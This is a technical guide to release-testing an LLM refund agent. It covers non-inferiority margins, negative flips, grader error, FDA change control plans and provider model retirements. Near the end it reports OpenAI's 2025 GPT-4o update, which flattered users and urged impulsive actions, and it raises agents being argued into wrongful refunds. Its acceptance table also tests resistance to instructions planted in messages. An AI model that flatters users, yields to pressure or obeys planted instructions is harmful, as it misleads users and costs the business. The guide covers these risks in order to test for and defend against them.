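Most changes to the refund agent, such as a new tone or a cheaper model, are not meant to raise its success rate but must not lower it. Many teams would test for a difference, find none that is statistically significant and release the change. This approach is flawed because a small test rarely finds a significant difference, so teams can get more changes released by testing less.

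*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a new model is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 10 points. A team that blocks a release only when it detects harm will release this model 56% of the time. A team that requires evidence of no harm will release it less than 0.1% of the time. The paper also simulates an update with 32 categories of test cases, one of which got worse by slightly more than the tolerance. The first rule released the update in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. Most of those releases would have mattered little because the harm barely exceeded the tolerance, so the 20-point example is the better argument for requiring evidence of no harm.

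The second rule is a non-inferiority test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, and requires the tester to set it before seeing the data. It uses 2 percentage points and advises a smaller margin where a wrong action is much worse than a review. The new version passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in its success rate includes no drop as large as the margin or larger.

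If the versions are equally good and disagree on 5% of conversations, a paired test with 80% power needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / margin².

This gives 440 conversations for a margin of 3 points, 980 for 2 points and 3,900 for 1 point. The shop's current set of 300 would support a margin of about 3.6 points.

The table shows three possible results of a test with 980 conversations and a margin of 2 points.

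| Got worse | Got better | Change in success rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | −0.1 points | −1.5 to +1.3 | Pass |
| 32 | 20 | −1.2 points | −2.7 to +0.2 | Inconclusive |
| 60 | 15 | −4.6 points | −6.3 to −2.9 | Fail |

People argue about the middle row. McNemar's test shows no significant difference there, so a team looking for evidence of harm would release the change. But the new version could be 2.7 points worse, a drop the shop had decided was too large.

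*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed versions of coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. At two of the three model sizes it reports, the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Both results would have passed with a slightly wider margin, and a team that wants to ship can find reasons to widen it.

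An average can also hide a fall on one important requirement, so the shop should test R4 and R5 (what to do when a tool fails) separately as well. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a release has to pass every test, each test can keep the ordinary 5% level without increasing the risk of a harmful release. But good versions will fail more often. If two independent tests each have 80% power, an equally good version will pass both only 64% of the time.

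Frequent small edits need a safeguard too. *TAME* (2026) simulated a long series of prompt edits judged on small samples, starting from a strong prompt. When any higher-scoring edit was accepted, 45% of the accepted edits brought no real gain, and in seven of ten series the prompt at some point fell more than 2 points below an earlier version. When an edit had to score at least one standard error higher, no series fell that far, and the final gain was about the same with a third as many edits.

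### Cases that flip from right to wrong

A new version that scores better on average may still fail on conversations that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call these failures negative flips, and the negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version gets wrong. The idea comes from work on image recognition by Yan and colleagues in 2021, and Xie and colleagues applied it to language models the same year.

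Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied six updates of open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 points. In the five updates between comparable models, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the usable problems in a programming test, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems their predecessors had solved. In another test, an old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor answered "howler monkey". Sheng and Lu also looked for a warning sign, such as low confidence, that would predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update, but found none that worked across all tasks and updates.

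They ran each model once per question at temperature zero, so they could not measure how much a model's usual answer varies. Cacioli addressed this by running each question ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 on average, but it was reliably worse on 10.3% of the questions and reliably better on 11.0%. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5 and was reliably worse on 12.7%. Half of the questions that changed reliably in the Qwen update changed by at least nine answers out of ten. The losses were concentrated in particular subjects, physics for Llama and law for Qwen, so a law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have got a model that was worse at law.

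Single runs were a poor way to find these changes. In the Llama update, one run at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and 25% of the apparent flips were noise. All the models in both studies are small and now old, so the percentages may not apply to the hosted model behind the refund agent, but the general pattern of a small net gain made up of larger gains and losses probably does.

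The shop will see flips even if nothing has changed. If each of its 300 conversations had a 5% chance of failing on any run, comparing the agent with itself would produce about 14 flips from right to wrong. To separate these from real losses, the shop can run both versions ten more times on every flipped conversation. It should count only the new runs, because it picked these conversations for their unusual first results. Someone should then read the conversations that did get worse. A needless handover can count toward the average, but a new way of paying the wrong customer should stop the release whatever the average is.

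### Errors made by the grading model

The arithmetic so far assumes that every conversation is marked correctly, but the shop's grading model marks many of them and makes mistakes. Suppose it passes 98% of good conversations and catches 80% of bad ones. If the agent's true success rate falls from 95% to 92%, the marked rate falls from 94.1% to 91.8%. Because the measured fall is 2.3 points instead of 3, the unpaired test needs about 1,880 conversations per version instead of 1,060.

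*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring both error rates on a sample that people have also marked, and then correcting the result. The correction is

true rate = (marked rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of good conversations that the grader passes and specificity is the share of bad ones that it catches. The confidence interval also has to allow for uncertainty in these two figures.

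That uncertainty can be large. If people mark 200 ordinary conversations, only about ten will be failures, and a grader that catches eight of those ten could have a true specificity between 44% and 97%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small marked samples make the correction unstable and that no statistical method fully corrects for a poor grader. The shop should add many known failures to its marked sample, including some from the new version. A grader may, for instance, pass more failures when the reply is apologetic, which would make a change of tone look safer than it is.

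Replacing the grader with a newer model can make it worse. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade search results from 0 to 3 with unchanged instructions. When they moved from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, exact agreement with human grades fell from 55.80% to 35.63%. With a different set of grading instructions, the same update raised agreement from 38.95% to 45.06%. Four grades are harder to match than pass or fail, but a user could not have predicted from the newer model itself whether agreement would rise or fall. The shop should check an updated grader against human marks again and also use it to regrade the old agent's conversations, so that the same grader scores both versions of the agent.

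The safest approach is to use the grading model as little as possible. Li and colleagues judged every task by the final state of the database, and found that many failed runs had ended normally after valid actions. A grader that read only the conversation could have passed those runs. The refund agent's tests can check in code whether the agent refunded the right amount on the right order, which leaves the grading model to judge only tone and clarity.

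### Test sets that wear out, and what testing costs

A test set becomes less useful as people reuse it. Each time someone reads the failures and rewords the prompt until those conversations pass, the score rises faster than the agent improves. Choosing the best of many candidates has the same effect, even if nobody reads the cases. Zhang and colleagues simulated a team that tries 100 slightly harmful versions on the same data and releases any that passes. The team released a harmful version in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% when a stricter threshold accounted for the number of attempts.

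The shop should therefore use the conversations it hides from the prompt's editor only for release decisions, and tell the editor only the overall result. When someone has to read a flipped conversation from this release set, the shop retires it and adds a new one on the same subject, because deleting the failures without replacing them would make the set easier. The 10,000 real conversations a month provide plenty of material, but someone has to write down the correct outcome for each. In the procedure Zhang and colleagues propose, a version that fails is repaired, and the repaired version counts as a new attempt that needs new data.

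Bhardwaj estimates that a full regression check of 50 scenarios, with 100 runs each, would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for long, complex tasks at $5 to $15 a run. His own experiments, on shopping, customer-support and coding agents with five models, took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents a run. At that price, the shop could run 980 conversations on both versions for about $60, far less than it will cost to write and mark them.

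He also tested ways to use fewer runs. In sequential testing, the tester looks at the results after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough in either direction. This reduced the number of runs by 78%. Sequential testing needs its own thresholds, because someone who keeps checking an ordinary test and stops at the first good result will approve too many bad versions. Another method compares the pattern of steps and tool calls, and detected 86% of changes in an experiment where pass-or-fail results detected none. The changes it detects are differences in the agent's behaviour, which may or may not be problems. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from analysing recorded runs, which cannot show how a new prompt or model will behave.

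### The shop's rules for a release

Bhardwaj allows a test to pass, fail or be inconclusive. The shop needs the inconclusive verdict because, with 80% power, one in five equally good versions will not pass. Zhang and colleagues keep the old version whenever the evidence is insufficient. In their trials on a small public data set, this happened every time because they had too few test cases. A shop that sets narrow margins without collecting enough conversations will never be able to change anything.

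If the shop wants the option of adding conversations after an inconclusive result, it has to plan for this at the start. A simple way is to allow two analyses of the data and use a 97.5% interval for each instead of 95%. The margin also applies to the comparison with the fixed older baseline.

The table applies to major changes, and its numbers assume the versions disagree on 5% of conversations. The clean runs test the most serious requirement that still depends on the model (R4 for the refund agent), and they can be part of the main set. For a minor change, such as a corrected typo, the shop can use the first row.

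| Assurance level | Conversations, each run on both versions | Margin | Clean runs on the most serious requirement | If the result is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 440 | 3 points | 300 (at most 1 failure in 100) | The owner may release the change after reading every flip from right to wrong, and records the reasons |
| Medium | 980 | 2 points | 600 (at most 1 in 200) | Keep the old version; add new conversations once, if the plan allowed for it; otherwise revise the change and start again |
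| High | 3,900 | 1 point | 3,000 (at most 1 in 1,000) | Keep the old version; move the requirement into code or give the decision to a person, then test again with new conversations |

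## Approving some changes in advance

The shop can test a new version of its agent in an afternoon, but a medical device maker may also have to wait for the regulator. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) that the median time from submission to clearance was 151 days for AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. A maker that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had cleared the last one.

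In a predetermined change control plan, a device maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan while it is assessing the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without another application.

### The law and the guidance

The legal basis is section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4), which Congress added in December 2022. The FDA may authorise a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't sell a faulty product on the promise of a later improvement. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device its clearance was based on. The FDA may require a plan to include labelling, performance requirements and notification if the device does not work as intended.

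The statute gives little detail on what else a plan should contain. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) provides that detail for AI devices. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in August 2025 (on the 18th, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens). The agency's summary of the new version describes the same three parts, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) mentions a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the 2024 version also had. The basic scheme therefore carried over, but a maker writing a plan now should follow the 2025 wording.

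### The three parts of a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples from 2024 is a program for intensive care units. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain the model later to reduce false alarms.

The first part of the plan, the description of modifications, lists each change and the performance the maker expects from it. Here, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that the program detects. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will apply each update, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans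 for automatic updates, and suggests that makers set boundaries on what such updates can alter.

The modification protocol covers how the maker will collect data and keep the test data away from developers, what it may retrain, which statistical tests a new version must pass, and how it will install the update and inform users. A table links each change to the methods that apply to it. If a version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release that change. The maker may repeat the tests if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

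The third part is the impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For instance, a model retrained to give fewer alarms might be safe with the existing sensors but miss emergencies with a newly approved sensor that gives a weaker signal.

### Changes that fall outside a plan

The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use, and generally within its approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from a new source, and improving performance for a subgroup of patients the device already covers.

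If the retrained intensive care program could also predict instability before it begins, that would be valuable, but the maker would need a new application because the plan has no method for testing predictions. In another of the FDA's examples, software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays learns to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) just as accurately. The maker needs a new application for that too, because the plan did not include the new function.

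A listed change can still fall outside the plan if the maker departs from the protocol. In one example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method for deciding what the right answer is. The FDA would require a new application even though the retraining was on the list.

If a maker departs from its authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", which means that nobody may sell it across state lines. The FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. A maker may choose not to use its plan, or may file an ordinary application instead. The FDA will generally have to review changes to the plan itself, since otherwise a maker could relax its acceptance criteria after seeing disappointing results.

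### Few makers use them

Most AI devices have no such plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Dabek and colleagues in *JAMA Health Forum*. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The researchers found all four elements they looked for in 72% of those plans: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and arrangements for notifying users. The most common way to notify users was to change the labelling or instructions.

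Other counts are hard to reconcile. Almarie and colleagues searched the FDA's published summaries by hand and found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) reports 53 devices with plans up to the end of 2024, of which only 15 were AI devices.

The difference between 28 and 15 is unexplained, and either figure fits within Dabek's total of 43. If Almarie's count is right, 2023 and 2025 together produced only 15 plans, so use fell sharply just after the FDA published its final guidance. If Carvalho's is right, 28 of the 43 plans date from 2025, and use was growing. Growth seems more likely, which favours the lower count for 2024, but the studies may have defined a plan differently. In all three studies, the large majority of makers do without a plan.

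Almarie and colleagues attribute the low use to uncertainty about how to put a plan into practice and to the newness of the FDA's expectations. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with varying experience had obtained plans, and concluded that the barriers remain unidentified. Another reason may be that the rules require a maker to know its next changes well enough to specify the tests for them, and to do extra work before the first sale for a benefit that comes later, if at all. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for industry, stresses that plans are optional.

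### One real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 along with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2, which IMVARIA, its maker, developed under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these is missing, the program uses version 1.

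The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data they had not used to train either one. Surgical tissue samples were available for nearly 95% of them, so the diagnoses were unusually reliable.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF whom it identified (sensitivity) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
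| Other patients whom it correctly excluded (specificity) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The versions agreed on 290 patients, or 96.7%. Judging by the totals, version 2 was correct for eight of the other ten patients and version 1 for two. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The paper claims only a modest gain. It gives a p-value of 1.00 for the comparison. McNemar's test produces that value if it compares how often each version indicated IPF (63 times for both) instead of how often each was correct.

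To pass, version 2 had to show that its sensitivity and specificity were each less than 10 percentage points below version 1's. It passed easily, but the margin is wide. If specificity fell by 10 points, about 22 more of the 217 patients without IPF would get a false positive. By a standard approximation, version 2 would still have passed on sensitivity if it had missed five of the 34 IPF cases that version 1 diagnosed correctly and caught one that version 1 missed.

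The plan rightly fixed the margin in advance, but the way it chose the margin is questionable. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that they anchored it to the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity, that interval runs from 31.0% to 51.7%, so its lower end is 10 points below the estimate. A margin set this way depends on the number of patients in the first study, so a smaller study would have produced a more lenient margin. The margin should depend on how many missed diagnoses doctors and patients could accept in exchange for the benefits of an update.

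As a second safeguard, the plan required version 2 to meet the targets set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Fixed targets like these limit how far performance can decline in total, however many updates follow.

The 300 patients came from the study that had supported version 1's authorisation. Reusing their data allowed a paired comparison and saved the cost of a new clinical study. But IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on this group, and the paper acknowledges that the result is not an independent external validation. As with the shop's test conversations, the risk of bias will grow if the company tests later versions on the same patients. The FDA asks makers that reuse test data to explain how they will prevent this bias.

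At least one author is also affiliated with IMVARIA, and the details of the model and its training are proprietary. An outside group could still check the statistics, because the case-level results are available on request. The most useful check would be on the 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind the product is intended for. In that group, version 2 identified 23 of 40 patients with IPF and version 1 identified 22.

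### Small losses that add up

Suppose a device is right 90% of the time and its plan allows each version to be up to 3 percentage points worse than the one before. Ten updates that each lose 3 points would take it to 60%, and every update would be within the limit.

A proper non-inferiority test makes that exact sequence very unlikely, because a version that is worse by the full margin passes only about 2.5% of the time. Versions with smaller losses pass more often. With the refund agent's 980 conversations and margin of 2 points, a version that is half a point worse will pass about 56% of the time. Ten such releases would lower the agent's success rate from 95% to 90%, which means 500 more failed conversations a month.

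The shop's release rules limit this by also comparing each new version with a fixed older baseline. Once the total loss reaches 2 points, the next version has only about a 2.5% chance of passing. Comparing only with the original would miss the loss of later improvements. If updates had raised the device from 90% to 95%, a version that fell back to 90% would still match the original. The FDA's 2024 guidance asks for both comparisons.

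Section 515C applies a similar rule between devices. A maker seeking 510(k) clearance must compare its product with the version of an older device that the FDA originally authorised. A version later altered under a plan can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application. Without this rule, a decline in one product could lower the standard for the next.

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied the statistics of this drift in a 2021 paper on approval policies for machine learning devices. Drug researchers call it biocreep, and it can happen when they test each new drug against a slightly worse predecessor. In the paper's simulations, performance regularly declined under simple policies that did not control errors across the whole series of updates. Policies that did control them limited bad approvals, with little effect on the approval of useful updates.

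### Replacing a language model

The FDA's definition of AI is broad enough to cover language models, but its 2024 guidance is mainly about other devices. All six of its examples involve programs that analyse signals, images or patient data, and many of its recommendations assume that the maker trains the model. For example, the FDA recommends that the protocol explain how the data used to train, tune and test each version relate to one another, and that it justify any change to the model's architecture.

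A maker that rents a language model usually can't supply this information. It also can't easily show that its test cases are independent of the training data, since the provider may have trained the model on published medical cases. A plan to adopt whatever model the provider releases next would therefore fit the guidance poorly. The FDA would be more likely to authorise a plan that named one particular replacement and included tests on unpublished patient records, because it would know which model it was authorising.

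### A plan for the refund agent

No regulator reviews the refund agent, but the shop's own approvals cause a similar, smaller delay. A new tone needs approval from the head of customer service, and a change to the returns policy also needs approval from finance. With a plan, the heads of customer service, finance and quality approve a short list of changes once. A second person in customer service can then release any change on the list as soon as quality confirms that it has passed.

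Like the FDA's plans, this one should cover only changes that would otherwise need higher approval. Correcting a typo is already a minor change, so it doesn't belong on the list.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Applies to | The baseline of 1 December 2026; the plan lapses if the agent's model changes |
| Allowed changes | 1. Tone and wording, in the part of the prompt that contains no refund rules<br>2. The number of passages the policy search returns, between three and eight<br>3. A longer returns period in the holiday season, up to 60 days, from 15 November to 31 January |
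| Never allowed under the plan | Changes to refund limits, tools, permissions, safeguards, the model, the grading model or the plan itself; new languages or new tasks |
| Tests | All code tests; 1,400 hidden conversations on the new version, the current one and the 1 December baseline, including 600 for R4 (the returns policy); for change 2, the fixed search questions; for change 3, orders 59, 60 and 61 days old |
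| Thresholds | No drop of 2 points or more against either older version; a success rate whose 95% interval lies above 92%; no failures in the 600 conversations for R4 |
| Notice | A note to customer service and finance on the day of release, with the change and the test results; for change 3, the new period on the returns page before the agent applies it |
| Automatic stop | Refunds reach $40,000 in a day; one customer's order details reach another; or staff find four or more wrong refunds in a weekly sample of 200 conversations |
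| After a stop | The previous baseline returns, and nobody uses the plan until its three approvers have reviewed the cause |

The main benefit of planning ahead is having time to prepare. The shop knows every summer that it will probably extend the holiday returns period in November, so it can write the tests in July and finance can estimate the cost without a deadline. The extension changes the correct answer in some conversations, such as one about a 45-day-old order. The quality team has to leave those conversations out of the comparison with older versions and check them against the new policy.

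The shop needs 1,400 conversations instead of 980 because it uses each set for up to four releases. To keep the total risk of approving a harmful version roughly where it was, the quality team judges each attempt with a 98.75% interval instead of 95%. Under the earlier assumption that versions disagree on 5% of conversations, this requires

*n* = (2.50 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 1,400.

Four separate sets of 980 would require about 3,900. After the fourth attempt, whether it passes or fails, the shop needs a new set.

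The comparison with the 1 December baseline will become harder to pass as the agent changes. A version that is as good as the baseline but disagrees with it on 10% of conversations will pass only about 45% of the time. When good changes start to fail for this reason, the three approvers should review everything that has changed since December and approve a new baseline. The 92% floor stays the same, so that repeated resets cannot gradually lower the agent's quality.

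The automatic stop needs thresholds that chance alone will seldom trigger. If the agent makes wrong refunds in one conversation out of 200, the most that R4 allows, a weekly sample of 200 will contain four or more of these conversations only about 2% of the time. At five times that rate, the figure is about 74%. A sudden jump to many wrong refunds a day would probably reach the $40,000 limit before it showed up in the weekly sample.

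If someone skips a step, even for a good reason, the change goes back to the ordinary approval process. Suppose the provider withdraws the grading model in November and the quality team marks the holiday tests with its successor. The new grader may be better, but it is a different reference standard from the one the approvers accepted, as in the FDA's ventilator example. The head of finance would then have to look at the results before the agent starts accepting 60-day returns.

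## Depending on a model that someone else changes

The shop's plan for pre-approved changes lapses if the agent's model changes, and the shop does not control when that happens. The provider can retire the model, change the software around it or, under some terms, answer requests with a different model. Makers of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants also buy parts from companies that never worked to the industry's standards, and each industry has rules for accepting those parts.

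### How the older industries accept a part they did not build

IEC 62304 treats such a part as SOUP (software of unknown provenance). For every safety class, the maker records the part's name, manufacturer and exact version. In classes B and C, the maker also specifies what the part must do, how well it must do it, and what hardware and software it needs. If a failure of the part could contribute to a hazardous situation, the maker must check any list of known faults the supplier has published for that version. The maintenance plan must cover the part's upgrades, fixes and obsolescence.

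The rule about faults depends on the supplier publishing them. Model providers describe some weaknesses when they release a model, but unlike database vendors, they rarely keep an up-to-date numbered list. The shop therefore has to compile its own from failed conversations.

Under DO-178C, which is stricter, commercial software in an aircraft should meet the same objectives as software written for that aircraft, and the applicant has to fill any gaps in the supplier's records. For "previously developed software", the developer can reuse evidence from an earlier approval but must analyse every difference, such as modified code, a different aircraft or a new compiler. An applicant may also offer a product's service history, which is persuasive only if the product ran in similar conditions, users reliably reported its problems, and somebody controlled and recorded its changes throughout. A rented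 model has no requirements or trace to inspect, and its service history is weak evidence because the customer can't tell what the provider changed.

Nuclear practice suits a deployer better. Plants need parts such as relays and controllers from manufacturers without an Appendix B quality programme. Part 21 of the NRC's regulations allows the plant, or a company working for it, to "dedicate" a commercial part for safety use. The plant first names the part's critical characteristics, meaning the properties that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that it will do its safety job. It then verifies them by one or more of four methods, which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) set out in 1988:

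- testing or inspecting the part after delivery;
- surveying the supplier's quality controls;
- inspecting the work at the supplier's factory;
- relying on the performance record of the part or supplier.

Under the NRC's Generic Letter 89-02, a plant should not use the last method alone unless the record comes from industry-wide data that apply directly to the part's intended use, and an audit has confirmed that the manufacturer controls its design changes. EPRI's 1996 guidance on digital equipment adds characteristics that testing cannot fully establish, such as how the supplier handles changes and reports errors.

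### Dedicating the refund agent's model

The shop can write its own list in an afternoon. The table gives six characteristics, and the failure rates the shop will accept determine how many runs each one needs.

| Critical characteristic | Acceptance test |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the tool formats | 1,000 tool requests, none of them malformed |
| Refuses refunds outside the policy (R4) | 600 conversations without a wrong refund, some with customers who insist |
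| Hands over when a tool fails (R5) | 300 conversations in which a test tool returns an error or nothing; no payment in any |
| Ignores instructions planted in messages, notes or documents | 300 conversations with planted instructions; no tool request that follows one |
| Replies promptly and in full | 1,000 conversations spread over a working week; 99% of replies within 20 seconds, none cut off |
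| Stays the same while its name stays the same | The approved name in every response; 100 fixed conversations a day, with fewer than 12 failures |

Testing covers the first five. A small customer mostly can't use the other methods. The shop can't inspect the provider's training or servers, and in place of a survey it has only the provider's published documents and any independent audit reports. Its own logs provide a performance record, but if the provider has changed something in the meantime, that record has the same weakness as an aircraft product's service history.

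The sixth characteristic needs a different approach. A plant can inspect a relay and store it, and the relay will be the same next month. The shop's model runs on someone else's computers, where it can change, so the shop has to keep testing it for as long as the agent runs.

### What a fixed name covers

Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID. It can still update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, and these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

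Engineers can't reliably tell whether a model name refers to a fixed snapshot by checking it for a date. For older Anthropic models, a name without a date, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, was an alias for the latest dated version. Names since the 4.6 generation, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have no date, but each refers to one fixed snapshot.

Microsoft, which sells models from several companies through its Foundry service, made a broader promise in May 2026. It said that once a model is generally available (released for production use), its weights and interface are fixed, and security patches to the software that runs it do not affect outputs. The number of requests a server processes in the same batch can already change an answer, so the promise about patches can only mean that they cause no systematic change.

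Google's Gemini API offers much less protection. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released for production use only eight weeks earlier, and began routing requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. A deployer that had pinned an exact version therefore got a different model without changing anything.

Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, gives two later cases. In September, Google told customers that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated. On 2 November it announced that from 1 December it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, with interface changes that could break customers' code. On 1 December it gave two weeks' notice that Gemini 4 Carbon would replace Gemini 4 Argon, which was then seven weeks old. It warned that Carbon can spend longer on complex tasks and cost more per request.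 It also assured customers that existing integrations would keep working because both models have the same interface, but a compatible interface is not evidence that the new model will follow the shop's returns policy.

The shop's alarm on the model name will catch such a switch only if the provider returns the name of the model that actually answered, so the shop should check that the provider does this before relying on the alarm.

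### Notice periods and the time to re-test

Suppose the shop needs a week to adapt its code to a new model, a week to run the tests and read the flips, and two weeks to release the new version gradually. If everything passes, the move takes 28 days. Each failed attempt adds 21 days. The shop spends two weeks revising the prompt while two people write 980 new conversations, each writing about 50 a day, and then spends a week repeating the tests.

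The shop should expect at least one failure. If the two models disagree on 10% of conversations, an equally good replacement will pass the 980-conversation test only about half the time.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Notice for previews can be much shorter, such as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 got six months, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027.

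Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. Every retirement it had announced with a date in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives six months' notice for most models launched since 7 September 2026 and 45 days for the others.

| Provider | Notice | At retirement | Failed attempts the shop could afford |
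|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 retirements | Requests fail | Seven, or three |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail | One |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail | Seven, or none |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | 60 days, with the date set at launch | Most deployments upgrade automatically unless the customer turns this off | One |
| Google's Gemini API | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro; 14 for Gemini 4 Argon | A successor answers | None; 14 days is too short even if everything passes |

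Bad timing can make this worse. Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. A shop whose agent ran on that model would have to replace it during the shop's busiest months, while the agent was applying the holiday returns policy.

A deployer can start preparing for a model's retirement before the provider sends notice. When Microsoft launches a model, it sets a retirement date 18 months ahead, although customers can usually test the official replacement only for about the last 90 days. Anthropic gives an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI includes any planned shutdown date in model data that a program can query, so a deployer can check it automatically every day.

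Retirement also undermines the shop's release rules. When a test is inconclusive, the rule is to keep the old version, but after the retirement date there is no old version to keep. The shop also can't compare a new agent with a fixed older baseline on new test conversations, because the retired model can no longer answer them. Before the retirement date, the shop should therefore run the old agent on a large reserve of hidden conversations and store the results. Even then, it can compare a new agent with the old one only on those conversations, and it will eventually use them up.

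Providers retire features as well as models. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools and its stored, reusable prompts for shutdown on 30 November 2026. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling settings from the October 2026 version of its interface. The shop should keep its own copies of prompts, tests and results, and expect providers to withdraw some of the items listed in the manifest.

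### Faults that got past the providers' own tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the offline evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, the small group given the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

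By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began withdrawing the update, a process that took about 24 hours. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have caused the problem together. One was an additional training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

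If the model is overly agreeable, customers could argue with the agent until it pays, so the R4 tests include people who insist. OpenAI now says it will block launches over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results are good. The shop could give the same power to the person who reads the flipped conversations.

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were in the infrastructure that served its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. A forum thread, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), quotes Anthropic's finding that a routine load-balancing change made the routing fault worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On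 Google Cloud's service, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests over about three weeks, so two deployers could have had very different experiences of the same model.

Users noticed these faults first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that their complaints initially looked like normal variation, and also mentions the difficulty of running the service on three hardware platforms. Anthropic wrote in its post-mortem that its evaluations had not captured the problems users described, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

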